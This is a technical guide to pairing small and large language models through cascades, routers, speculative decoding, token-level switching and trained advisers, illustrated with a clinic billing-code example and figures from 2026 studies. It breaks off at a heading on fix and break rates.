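Once the cascade is running, the small model's confident errors go unrecorded because nobody checks the answers it keeps. To find them, the clinic can send a small random share of all notes, perhaps 2 per cent, to both models whatever the score, and have a member of staff check the codes. The results also update the table above. The sample has to be large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. For example, if staff find 33 errors in 500 kept answers, the true rate is probably between 5 and 9 per cent.

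The clinic can monitor the escalation rate for free and should investigate if it rises or falls. A rise may mean harder notes are arriving, and a fall may mean the classifier has become overconfident. The clinic should also set the threshold again after any change to the prompt, the format of the notes, the list of codes or either model, including retraining the classifier on the large model's answers to escalated notes. If only the price changes, the clinic can adjust the threshold without new labels. If the cost of a large-model call halves, the bar in the clinic's table drops from 10 points to 5, and the fourth group becomes worth escalating too.

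## Choosing a model in advance or switching during an answer

A cascade runs the small model on every query, even when it then discards the answer. A router avoids this extra computation by choosing a model from the query alone. Other methods divide a single answer between the two models, sometimes token by token.

### Training a router

The builder runs every candidate model on a set of past queries and records whether each answer was right and what it cost. A predictor then learns to estimate each model's chance of being right from the text of the query. For a new query, the router picks the model with the highest value of

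predicted chance of a right answer − λ × predicted cost

where λ converts cost into accuracy. In the clinic's example, a call to the classifier costs 1 unit, a call to the large model 10 and a wrong code 100, so λ is 1/100. If the router gives the classifier a 72 per cent chance on a note and the large model 88 per cent, the values are 0.71 and 0.78, and the note goes to the large model.

The clinic's cascade escalated 60 per cent of notes and cost 7 units per note. A router that sends the same notes directly to the large model costs 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4 units per note, plus the cost of running the router. The saving is larger when the small model reasons at length, and nobody waits for two answers in a row.

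However, a router that chooses in advance can't use anything the small model's answer would have revealed, including its deferral score. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, measured how well routers predict whether the small model will be right. A predictor that used only a numerical summary of the query had an AUROC of 0.59 on the kinds of question it was trained on and 0.55 on new kinds, where 0.5 is chance. Their own router, which uses the small model's internal activity after that model has processed the query but before it writes anything, reached 0.69 and 0.65. The owner of a small specialised model can usually access this activity. But predicting whether the small model will be right doesn't show whether the large model would do any better.

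Some routers learn from people's preferences instead of marked answers. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* describes one, RouteLLM, that predicts which of two models' responses a person would prefer. RouteLLM also works on pairs of models it was not trained on, but less well when the queries on which one model outperforms the other are different for the new pair.

### Commercial routers against a random choice

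Routers on sale in 2026 did no better than choosing models at random in the broadest recent test. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions from 17 benchmarks. Their baseline chose randomly between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in proportions that made its average cost equal to the router's. No router beat the baseline, and the shortfalls ranged from 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points. Only the smallest shortfall was within the margin of error, and it came from a router fitted on the researchers' own training questions.

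The choice of models mattered more than the routing. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 1.6 points below Opus 5 and cost 96 per cent less, so no router could gain much by choosing between them. The researchers, from Fastino Labs, built a router for this pair, and it also did no better than choosing at random.

The commercial routers also tended to route questions by type rather than difficulty. If the maths questions in the training data are hard, such a router learns to send all maths to the strong model, including trivial sums. More data may not fix this. Wang and colleagues trained a difficulty predictor on ten times as much data, but it got no better at ranking questions by difficulty within an unfamiliar benchmark. This suggests that a query's text gives limited information about how hard it is.

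Their criticism that routers fail to send the hardest questions to the strong model is less convincing. Their own analysis shows that the strong model's advantage is greatest on moderately hard questions, because both models fail the hardest ones. Under the escalation rule from the previous section, it therefore makes sense not to send the hardest questions to the strong model. They argue that users would still want the better model to try, but present this as a judgement that readers may reject.

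All 26 models in the study were general-purpose, with similar strengths across subjects. A specialist trained on private records may differ more from its partner, in which case a router that only recognises the type of query could be useful. However, Moslem and Kelleher report that routers that sort queries by category can send jailbreak attempts to a weaker, less safe model.

### Routing collapse

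Trained routers often send nearly every query to one model, a failure called routing collapse. That model may be the most expensive or the cheapest, depending on how the builder sets up the training and the budget.

Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, studied routers' tendency to send almost every query to the most expensive model. They used RouterBench, a benchmark with stored answers from 11 models, and let each router pick any model whose cost fell within a budget. As the budget grew, several routers sent almost every query to GPT-4. A selector with access to every result, choosing the cheapest model among those tied for best, would have picked GPT-4 for fewer than 20 per cent of queries. On 94.7 per cent of queries, models with different prices tied for the best result.

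Moslem and Kelleher describe an earlier explanation by Lai and Ye, that small prediction errors decide the choice when two models are nearly tied. The newer experiments show that routers also learn which model is better overall and apply that to queries where it makes no difference. Random errors alone made a simulated router pick the more expensive of two tied models about half the time. Adding a small bonus for models that were better on average raised the share to between 68 and 79 per cent. Three kinds of trained router picked the more expensive model 79 to 98 per cent of the time, and removing each model's average score lowered this to between 46 and 49 per cent.

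Removing the averages often led to more wrong answers, because they help when the models really differ. Lai and colleagues instead train the router to prefer the cheaper model only when the results are equal or nearly equal. The λ in the formula above doesn't guarantee this. A router that predicts 70 per cent for the classifier and 85 per cent for the large model on every note will always choose the large model, because the 15-point gap exceeds the 9-point difference in cost.

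Garg and Sagtani (May 2026) found in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* that trained routers sent almost every query to the smallest and cheapest model. They labelled each query with the smallest of four Gemma 4 models, from 2 to 31 billion parameters, that a judge had given full marks. On the 3,000 test queries, always choosing the smallest model would match the label 79.3 per cent of the time. The three trained routers scored 79.27, 79.30 and 79.40 per cent. Two of them never correctly picked a larger model. The third correctly routed 3.6 per cent of the queries labelled with one of the larger models and none of those labelled with the other two. Routers trained on random numbers or shuffled labels also scored 79.30 per cent.

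How much such a collapse matters depends on the task. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, the smallest model answered 42.9 per cent correctly and the largest 83.3 per cent.

Garg and Sagtani recommend giving rare labels more weight in training. When they did this, the router correctly assigned 47, 13, 9 and 55 per cent of the queries belonging to the four models respectively, which they take as proof that the task can be learned. However, those figures average 31 per cent, and random guessing would average 25. Reweighting stopped the collapse, but the results do not show that the router could match queries to models.

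In *Breaking the Tie* (October 2026), Lu, Ji and colleagues attribute routers' poor performance on new queries, which they call "routing collapse", to noisy training labels. (They do not use the term to mean sending every query to one model.) When several models answer a training query correctly, a label that names only one of them is partly arbitrary, and the router learns that arbitrary choice. Their method groups similar queries and divides each query's label among only the models that answered it correctly. Each model's share depends on how many queries in the group it got right.

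With five models and seven benchmarks, these shared labels raised average accuracy from 71.30 to 79.79 per cent, which supports the diagnosis. The practical gain is much smaller, because simply sending each benchmark to the model that did best on it scored 78.82 per cent. A perfect selector would have scored 90.00 per cent, so Lu and colleagues' method closed about 9 per cent of the gap between that simple rule and perfect selection.

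These explanations are compatible. On most queries the models do equally well, so a router can't learn from most of the training data when to prefer one over another. A builder can check for collapse by counting how many queries the router sends to each model and comparing its performance with that of the best single model. The router's accuracy at predicting labels wouldn't reveal the collapse.

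### What distorts the apparent ceiling

Claims about how much a router could gain usually start from the oracle ceiling, the share of queries that at least one model gets right. Grading errors can make this ceiling look too low or too high. Garg and Sagtani's judge, which was itself one of the four models, gave none of them full marks on 17.0 per cent of queries, so the ceiling was 83.0 per cent. On MMLU, it gave full marks to 58.3 per cent of the largest model's answers, although 82.1 per cent were correct by the answer key. On MedQA, it gave full marks to 88.8 per cent when only 83.3 per cent were correct, apparently because it rewarded fluent medical prose.

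The researchers also capped answers at 256 tokens on MMLU, which cut off 65 per cent of them, and at 512 tokens on MedQA, which cut off 57 per cent. A cut-off answer often counts as a failure even when the model had found the right option, so the question can look as if no model could solve it.

The paper's corrected shares of unsolvable questions, about 17.9 per cent for MMLU and 16.7 per cent for MedQA, still need correcting because they are the largest model's error rates. The share that all four models miss is probably lower, since a smaller model will sometimes be right where the largest is wrong.

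Grading can also make models look more specialised than they are. The judge scored Llama 3.1 70B at 81.0 per cent on MMLU and the largest Gemma model at 58.3 per cent, and Garg and Sagtani conclude that knowledge questions should go to Llama. But the Gemma model scored 82.1 per cent when graded against the answer key.

Luck also inflates the ceiling. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) explains that the ceiling is usually calculated from one answer per model. If three models each have an independent 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, at least one will be right 87.5 per cent of the time, and the ceiling counts each of those times as a success that routing could reach. But a router chooses one model before seeing any answer, so it can't do better than 50 per cent. Estimating what a router could achieve therefore requires several answers from each model to each question.

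### Choosing the cheapest router that passes a test

A builder often has several routers, or several settings of one, and picks the cheapest that meets a target on sample data. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) examined this practice in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*. They used 20 per cent of the RouterBench data to build the routers, 20 per cent to choose among them and 60 per cent to test the chosen router. The targets set a maximum error rate on the queries the router accepted and a minimum share of queries it had to accept.

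At least one router passed in 91.82 per cent of cases. When the researchers deployed the cheapest one that passed, it missed its target on the new data 32.22 per cent of the time, by 3.15 points on average. The cheapest router that passes has often done so by chance on that sample, as with the smallest threshold that reaches a target. When the researchers chose a router on one sample and tested it on another, 21.08 per cent of deployed routers still missed the target.

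A safety margin worked much better. Requiring routers to beat both targets by 5 points cut the failures to 7.25 per cent. A 10-point margin cut them to 1.78 per cent, and a router was still deployed in 86.32 per cent of cases. The researchers' own method, which also allows for the uncertainty in each estimate, reached 0.73 per cent. Its routers cost more than twice as much to run as the cheapest ones that passed, but about the same as those chosen with the 10-point margin. The tests used stored benchmark answers split at random, so they don't show what happens when the queries change.

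### Speculative decoding

Routers and cascades take the whole final answer from one model. In speculative decoding, which Leviathan, Kalman and Matias published in 2023, the small model drafts a few tokens at a time and the large model checks them. The large model can compute its probabilities for four drafted tokens in one pass, which takes little longer than computing them for one because most of the time is spent moving the model's weights through memory.

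The small model gives token x probability q(x), and the large model gives it probability p(x). The system accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token x with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B, with q = (0.7, 0.3) and p = (0.5, 0.5).

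| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model drafts it | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| System accepts it if drafted | 0.5/0.7 = 5/7 | 1 |
| Drafted and accepted | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Drawn after a rejection | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The small model drafts A with probability 0.7, but the large model gives A only 0.5, so the system rejects two in seven drafts of A, or 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2 of all drafts. It chooses the replacement in proportion to how far the large model's probability for each option exceeds the small model's. This excess is max(0, 0.5 − 0.7) = 0 for A and max(0, 0.5 − 0.3) = 0.2 for B, so the replacement is always B. The final probabilities are 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for A and 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 for B, exactly those of the large model.

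The same holds for any number of tokens. The chance of drafting and accepting x is q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The chance of a rejection is 1 minus the sum of these over all tokens. Because the large model's probabilities add up to 1, this equals the sum of max(0, p − q), which is also what the leftover distribution divides by. The two cancel, so x appears with probability

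min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

The small model's errors therefore slow the system down but do not make its output less accurate. In the example, the system accepts 80 per cent of drafted tokens. If that rate held for drafts of four, each pass of the large model would yield 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36 tokens on average. The 1 is the token that the large model always supplies, either to replace a rejected token or to follow four accepted ones. If drafting a token takes a tenth as long as a large-model pass, the round takes as long as 1.4 passes, and the system runs 2.4 times as fast as the large model alone. At an acceptance rate of 20 per cent, a round yields 1.25 tokens and the system is slower than the large model alone.

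In *CITER*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested speculative decoding with Qwen2 models of 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. On maths problems, the large model rejected so many drafted tokens that the method moved more data through memory than using the large model alone. They also point out that speculative decoding doesn't reduce total computation, even when it saves time.

Because of the exact match, the small model's knowledge can't improve the answer. If a small model fine-tuned on the clinic's notes drafts the right reading of a local abbreviation but the large model gives it a low probability, the system will usually reject it. The builder also needs the large model's probabilities for every possible token, which many online interfaces don't provide.

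### Letting the small model's tokens stand

Other methods keep what the small model writes and call the large one only at chosen points. This can save more, but it does not guarantee the large model's quality. An unchecked early token also becomes part of the text that both models continue from.

Zheng and colleagues' method, CITER, adds a small network that decides which model writes each token. To label a training example, they check whether the small model's next token matches the reference answer, and then whether the large model's does. If neither matches, they keep the small model's token, complete the answer and check whether it is correct. This last step teaches the network how a token affects the rest of the answer. With it, CITER reached the same accuracy using up to 42 per cent less computation than a version without it.

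An example in the CITER paper shows how a single word can misdirect an answer. A farmer gives 20 chickens 3 cups of feed each per day, in three meals. The first two meals take 15 and 25 cups, so the last takes 20. Under Co-LLM, an earlier token-level method, the small model wrote that the farmer needs 60 cups for the "morning" meal. The answer then added another 60 for the afternoon and ended at 120. Under CITER, the large model wrote "day" at that point, and the final answer was correct. Across five benchmarks, CITER matched Co-LLM's accuracy with up to 27 per cent less computation, though the savings varied by task.

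In *RelayLLM* (January 2026), Huang, Zheng and colleagues trained the small model itself to decide when to call the large one. The small model writes a command that calls the large model for a given number of tokens. The large model continues the text so far, with the command removed, and then the small model resumes.

The training compares several attempts at each problem. If any attempt succeeds without the large model's help, unaided successes earn 1.5 points and aided ones earn 1 minus the share of tokens that the large model wrote. If only aided attempts succeed, unaided ones lose 1 point. If every attempt fails, aided ones earn a small reward equal to the large model's share of the tokens. Without the bonus for independence, that share rose from 1.07 to 4.10 per cent and accuracy hardly changed.

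The researchers used Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on six maths benchmarks.

| System | Average accuracy | Tokens from the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 42.50% | 0 |
| Small model after training on rewards, without help | 44.06% | 0 |
| CITER | 46.81% | 1.34% |
| RelayLLM | 49.52% | 1.07% |
| Large model alone | 54.12% | 100% |

RelayLLM closed 60 per cent of the gap between the small model and the large one. Huang and colleagues report a saving of 98.2 per cent compared with a router that picks a model at random. To match RelayLLM's accuracy, that router has to send about 60 per cent of the questions to the large model. RelayLLM uses the large model for 1.07 per cent of tokens, which is 98.2 per cent less than 60.

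That figure also counts only the tokens that the large model writes, but the model must first read the text so far. Suppose it writes 11 tokens of a 1,000-token answer in a single call at the halfway point. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, as at Opus 5's list prices, reading 500 tokens costs as much as writing 100. The call then costs about a tenth as much as having the large model write the whole answer, rather than a hundredth. Several calls would cost more unless the server stores the text between them.

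The small model also comes to depend on its partner. On the two hardest benchmarks, its accuracy fell from 15.00 to 11.93 per cent when the researchers blocked its calls to the large model, below the 13.18 per cent scored by the model trained without help. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter partner with a 14-billion-parameter one slightly lowered the overall average, so upgrading the large model may require retraining the small one.

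*Tandem* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) hands over from the large model to the small one once, instead of switching between tokens. The large model begins with up to 100 tokens of guidance on the goal, the plan, the relevant facts and the first steps. A classifier uses how predictable this text is to the small model to estimate whether the guidance is enough for a right answer. If not, the large model extends it to 500 tokens and then to 1,000. The small model then does the rest of the reasoning and writes the answer.

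On the MATH benchmark, a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters scored 80.90 per cent alone, and one with 7 billion scored 77.14 per cent. Tandem, using both models, scored 2.56 points higher than the large model alone, with 59 per cent of the computation. A fixed 100 tokens of guidance raised the small model's score to 78.74 per cent, with about a quarter of the large model's computation.

The large model gives its guidance first, so it can't correct mistakes the small model makes later. The small model also has to be able to use that guidance. When Fu and colleagues paired the weaker Qwen3-8B with the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy on MATH rose by only 2.86 points and stayed below what the large model achieved alone. They suggest that the small model couldn't fully interpret abstract guidance.

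## Training a small model to advise a large one

Adding a small model's advice to a large model's prompt can improve the large model's output without changing its weights. Anthropic's advisor tool reverses these roles, with a stronger model advising a cheaper one. Training the small model requires only text access to the large model and a way to score the large model's output. Because the small model is usually weaker, its advice helps only if it provides information the large model lacks or addresses mistakes the large model tends to make.

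### The training loop

Advice has no single correct answer, because the same sentence may help one executor and confuse another. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore score advice by how well the executor performs with it. The adviser reads a task and writes several pieces of advice. The executor attempts the task once with each piece, and a program scores the attempts. Training on these scores updates only the adviser.

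The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each piece of advice with the others written for the same task. If an attempt scores R, the advice behind it gets an advantage of

(R − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. Suppose the clinic trains a small language model to advise the large one on billing codes. It writes four pieces of advice about one note, and the large model finds the right code only with the first. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The first piece of advice gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Every token in the first becomes more probable, and every token in the others less so. If two of the four had succeeded, the advantages would have been 1 and −1, so a rare success earns more credit.

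If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, there is no difference to learn from and the calls are wasted. Asawa and colleagues therefore removed coding tasks that their executor never solved in five unaided attempts.

Most of the cost of training comes from calls to the executor. With 200 tasks, 20 passes through them and 8 pieces of advice per task on each pass, training takes 32,000 calls, which Asawa and colleagues estimate would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model. They trained the adviser with cheap executors, then used it with expensive ones. An owner like the clinic also loses privacy if the large model runs in the cloud, because this schedule sends every training note there 160 times.

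### Results on tax, translation and coding

In the tax test, the executor calculates what a person owes from their financial details and the filing instructions. The adviser comments on this draft answer, and the executor revises it. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8 per cent alone, 52.0 per cent with an untrained adviser and 76.8 per cent with the trained one. The same adviser raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2 to 85.6 per cent, although the adviser's training had not involved GPT-5.2.

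The untrained adviser probably did harm because a comment makes the executor more likely to change its draft, even when the draft was right. Training has to teach the adviser when to leave an answer alone as well as how to correct one.

These percentages come from only 25 test problems, all from the benchmark's easiest level. The gain is 3 problems for GPT-4.1 mini and fewer than 5 for GPT-5.2. The advised model also gets a second attempt, which GPT-5.2 did not get when working alone, so part of its gain could come from revising.

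The translation test uses Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The test's metric, chrF, measures how closely the characters of a translation match those of a reference. On 50 test sentences, GPT-4o mini scored 33.1 alone, 33.2 with an untrained adviser and 45.8 with a trained one. A human expert scored 51.6. GPT-5 scored 46.2 alone and 47.8 with the adviser. The adviser helped GPT-5 much less because GPT-5 already had most of the knowledge that the adviser supplied to GPT-4o mini.

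For coding, Asawa and colleagues trained the adviser to save steps. An attempt that failed to fix the problem scored 0, and a successful one scored

0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) / 40

so a fix in 20 steps scored 0.75. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone fixed 61.2 per cent of 49 test problems in an average of 19.1 steps. An untrained adviser cut the steps to 13.7 but also cut the share of problems fixed to 52.6 per cent. The trained adviser restored the 61.2 per cent and needed 14.4 steps. With Gemini 3 Pro, it reduced the average from 31.7 steps to 26.3 without fixing fewer problems. That is a saving of 17 per cent. (The abstract credits Gemini 3 Pro with 24.6 per cent, which is the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash.) All the problems came from one software library, so the adviser may have learned that library rather than how to work efficiently in general.

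Training a 7-billion-parameter model to advise GPT-4o mini did not significantly improve results on ordinary competition maths. Asawa and colleagues conclude that the adviser had nothing to learn that GPT-4o mini hadn't already learned.

The advantage should last longest for facts that no general model could have learned. In one experiment, 100 invented users each wanted reviews of a particular length, and the adviser had to learn these lengths from the scores alone. GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 out of 1 without help, 0.63 with a prompt that listed every user's preference, and 0.85 with the trained adviser. The adviser picks out the preference relevant to the request, which GPT-4o mini did badly when it had to search a long list.

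If the larger model can be trained, training it directly is probably better than training a small model to advise it. On Kalamang, advice from a 3-billion-parameter model raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 31.2 to 39.0, while training the larger model directly raised it to 42.4.

### Branching from the middle of a task

In a long task, a single final score doesn't show which piece of advice changed the outcome. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) address this in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* with a method called Caddie. An executor starts a task, and the training program interrupts it at a random step. The adviser reads the transcript so far and writes 16 critiques. The program then runs 16 continuations from that step, each with a different critique, and scores each one 1 for success or 0 for failure. Since the earlier steps are identical, only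 the critiques and chance can explain why some continuations succeed and others fail.

A critique's score depends a good deal on luck. If the executor succeeds with probability q after a given critique, the average score of N continuations has a variance of q(1 − q)/N. With q = 0.6, that is 0.24 for one continuation and 0.048 for five. Polezhaev and colleagues tried both and found steadier progress with five but a similar final result, so they kept to one, which requires less computation.

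After training, the executor decides when to call the adviser, up to three times per task. Polezhaev and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for both roles and tested it on 200 questions from MuSiQue, each requiring two to four linked facts. When the executor searched 20 supplied passages, its success rate was 21.56 per cent alone, 23.25 per cent with the untrained adviser and 46.88 per cent with the trained one. When it searched Wikipedia instead, a separately trained adviser raised the success rate from 10.38 to 21.13 per cent.

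The adviser for supplied passages also helped much stronger executors that it had not been trained with. With its advice, Kimi K3, a large open model, improved from 38.56 to 51.00 per cent, and Qwen3.8-27B from 46.63 to 55.94. Their unaided scores probably understate their ability, because both models were limited to 8,192 tokens of context and the scorer accepted only exact matches with a reference answer. With Wikipedia, the gains were smaller, ranging from 0.8 points for Qwen3.8-27B to 6.2 for Kimi K3.

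Some advisers lowered success. The one trained on supplied passages cut Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 48.8 to 44.5 per cent on DeepDive, a set of hard web-search questions, though with 64 questions the drop could be chance. On the same questions, Qwen3.8-27B did slightly better with the adviser trained on Wikipedia than with no adviser. A large model that had not been trained to advise could lower success more. Success fell from 38.6 to 30.2 per cent when Kimi K3 advised itself on MuSiQue, and from 74.4 to 62.5 per cent when it advised Qwen3.8-27B on airline customer service.

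### When to search and when to stop

On DeepDive, the adviser trained on Wikipedia mostly told the executor either to search for something specific or to stop and answer. The 4-billion-parameter executor benefited most from being told to search, because it tended to answer before it had enough evidence. Qwen3.8-27B benefited most from being told to answer, because it tended to keep searching after it had found what it needed.

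In one example, the executor had already found the title of the paper it was looking for. An untrained adviser told it to check a co-author's university, so it spent the rest of its budget on that and never submitted a valid title. In the matching run, the trained adviser told it to submit the title, which was correct.

The adviser trained only with the smaller executor, and its prompt doesn't name the model it is advising. It can still give the two models different advice because it reads the transcript and can see whether it contains the evidence. This comparison is only descriptive, because the executors chose when to ask, and the tasks on which they received each kind of advice may have differed in other ways.

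### Learning from corrections as well as scores

A final score shows that an attempt failed but not what the adviser should have written. *ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds that information to the outcome-based training. Its 8-billion-parameter adviser can write advice or decline to before each of the executor's responses. After an imperfect attempt, a larger model reads the record and flags up to five points where the advice should have been different. A copy of the adviser that sees this feedback produces new token probabilities, which the adviser learns to match without seeing the feedback.

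The method uses only some of these corrections. For each piece of advice, the adviser calculates how probable it finds the executor's actual response with the advice in the prompt and without it. The score is the average over the response's tokens of

ln p(token with advice) − ln p(token without advice)

If the advice doubles every token's probability, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. If it raises every probability by a fifth, the score is 0.18. In one training run the threshold was 0.41, so the method would have used the first correction and dropped the second. The method ignores the sign of the score, and it always keeps corrections at points where the adviser should have given advice but didn't.

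Agrawal and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why extra corrections can hurt. In it, a single percentage describes how often the adviser chooses useful advice over useless advice. Corrections of preventable failures, which better advice could have avoided, pull this figure towards 80 per cent, while corrections of unpreventable failures pull it towards 50 per cent. As the adviser improves, preventable failures become rarer, so corrections of unpreventable ones make up more of the training. In their numerical example, the figure settles at 65 per cent when the method keeps every correction, and at 73 per cent when it keeps corrections of unpreventable failures only a quarter as often. The model assumes that these corrections favour useful advice less than the others do, which need not hold in practice.

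The experiments support the filter more directly. On BFCL-v3, which tests the use of software functions over several turns, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 61.4 per cent with an adviser trained only on outcomes. Adding every correction to the training raised the score to 62.7 per cent. Adding only the filtered corrections raised it to 67.8, while adding the same number chosen at random raised it to 62.9.

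In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critic models without using task outcomes. They had Claude Opus 4.6 criticise coding agents every five steps and trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate the critiques. The 4-billion model then wrote ten critiques at each point, and Opus picked the best and the worst for correctness and clarity. A second round of training raised the probability of the best critique relative to the worst. This method avoids rerunning the executor for every critique, but it rewards advice that Opus rates highly, whether or not the advice works.

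On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the trained 4-billion-parameter critic raised the success rates of six larger coding agents by 5.6 to 14.4 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B improved the most, from 20.4 to 34.8 per cent. Before training, the same critic had lowered that model's success rate to 16.8 per cent. The trained critic sometimes also reduced the total cost, because the agents needed fewer steps.

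In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026), the large model attempts each training task under several fixed strategies, and a language model that sees the results writes the advice that would have helped. The small adviser learns to write that advice from the task alone. If no strategy beats the large model's normal behaviour, the training label is to leave the strategy unchanged, which guards against needless intervention. With five strategies, 200 tasks need only about 1,000 runs of the large model. An 8-billion-parameter adviser raised a commercial financial research agent's score on a public benchmark from 52.9 to 56.6 per cent. The agent's own high-effort setting scored 56.0 per cent and cost more per query.

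The adviser can learn a general rule from hindsight, such as how to treat figures that a company doesn't disclose, but it can't learn to supply a fact about a particular task unless the task includes that fact.

### How trained advice fails

An adviser can become too specialised in the weaknesses of the executor it was trained with. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter executor itself on MuSiQue, which raised its score without an adviser from 21.6 to 49.7 per cent. The adviser trained with the original executor then added only 2 points, while a new one trained with the improved executor added almost 14. When Agrawal and colleagues swapped advisers between Gemini and Claude, the swapped advisers still helped, but less than advisers trained for the model they were advising. A builder who upgrades the large model should therefore expect to retrain the adviser.

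Outcome-based training can also teach the adviser to solve the problem itself instead of giving advice. Suppose general advice about a maths problem leads to success 60 per cent of the time, while a complete correct solution always succeeds because the executor copies it. The solution earns a higher average score, so training reinforces it. In Polezhaev and colleagues' maths experiments, the adviser began writing out solutions after a few hundred training steps. As with copied labels, the pair is then only as accurate as the small model.

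Tasks that require searches or other actions make this harder but don't rule it out. Polezhaev and colleagues instructed the adviser not to complete the task, yet in several of their examples it dictates the exact answer or function call.

Copying from the critic can help. When Gandhi and colleagues let Opus suggest specific code, Qwen3-32B solved 40.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 26.8 per cent when Opus gave only general guidance. In a sample of 50 problems, the agent copied more than 30 per cent of its final code from Opus in 23 cases with specific suggestions and in 1 case without. Copying can also go wrong. In one case Opus hedged between two designs, and the agent chose the wrong one and wrote 46 lines around it. Opus is also much stronger than the agent, and a small critic is less likely to suggest the right code, so Gandhi and colleagues trained theirs to give general guidance.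 Training on general critiques beat training on detailed ones by 1.2 points for one agent and 0.6 for another, differences too small to show which is better.

Branching takes a lot of compute when tasks are long, since every critique needs its own continuation. The program must also restore the exact state of the task each time. This is easy for searches in a fixed set of documents, but a coding task may involve changed files and running programs, and some outside services can't be reset at all.

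The timing of advice can matter as much as its content. When Polezhaev and colleagues advised the small executor at step 4 instead of step 3, its success on MuSiQue rose from 17.8 to 30.9 per cent. The best step differed between executors. Letting the executor decide when to ask removes the need to choose a step, but Asawa and colleagues found that frontier models rarely asked. Polezhaev and colleagues used prompts that push the executor to ask, including one that describes reviews as "part of the normal workflow, not a last resort". Even then, a fixed step sometimes worked better. With Wikipedia searches, Qwen3.8-27B scored 25.9 per cent when advised at step 4 and 19.1 per cent when it could ask once, at any step.

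Agrawal and colleagues let the adviser decide whether to give advice. In one of their runs, it gave none before 24 per cent of responses early in training and 44 per cent late in training. Gandhi and colleagues' critic gives feedback at fixed intervals. On one problem it gave much the same guidance 13 times, and the agent stopped following it.

### The controls a trial needs

As controls, a trial should run the executor with no adviser, with the untrained version of the small adviser, and with a prompted large model as adviser. The table compares these controls with the trained adviser in results from Asawa and colleagues (tax), Polezhaev and colleagues (MuSiQue with supplied passages, and ALFWorld, a simulated household), Gandhi and colleagues (SWE-bench Verified) and Agrawal and colleagues (BFCL-v3). Figures are success rates in per cent.

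| Task and executor | No adviser | Untrained small adviser | Prompted large adviser | Trained small adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 52.0 | Not reported | 76.8 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-4B | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| MuSiQue, Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B | 23.8 | 20.2 | 30.2 | 49.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 14.4 |
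| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | Not reported | 34.8 |
| BFCL-v3, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.8 | 56.1 | 59.2 | 67.8 |
| BFCL-v3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 63.1 |

The untrained adviser made the executor perform worse than it did with no adviser in six of the eight rows, so a builder who prompts a small model to give advice without training it should expect worse performance.

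Comparing trained and untrained advisers also shows how much of a gain comes from training. An extra message can help for reasons unrelated to its content, for example by reminding the executor to finish. Gandhi and colleagues instructed all their critics to recommend submitting the work when few steps remained. One of their agents, GLM-4.7-Flash, submitted its work in 36 per cent of attempts alone and in 70 per cent with the untrained critic. Its success rate rose from 21.6 per cent alone to 29.8 per cent with the untrained critic and 35.8 per cent with the trained one, so training accounted for about 6 of the 14 points gained.

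Comparing the trained small adviser with a prompted large one shows whether training was necessary. Opus was a far better adviser to Qwen3-32B than the trained 4-billion-parameter critic, but it made each task several times as expensive, so the choice depends on what a solved problem is worth. *RLPE* (2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for a larger one, and compares its prompts with those written by the same model before training and by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

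The clinic should add a run in which the small model does the coding alone. If its results match those of the advised pair, the large model is only copying the small model's advice. The clinic should also test on several hundred notes instead of 25, and record for each note whether the advice corrected a wrong code or made a right one wrong.

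## Running rounds of criticism and revision

In a revision loop, the executor and a critic pass a draft back and forth. The critic may be a second model, a program that runs tests, or the executor itself with a different prompt. Counting how many wrong answers a round corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong shows whether the round was worth running, and gives a rough forecast of how the next round will do.

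### Fix rates and break rates

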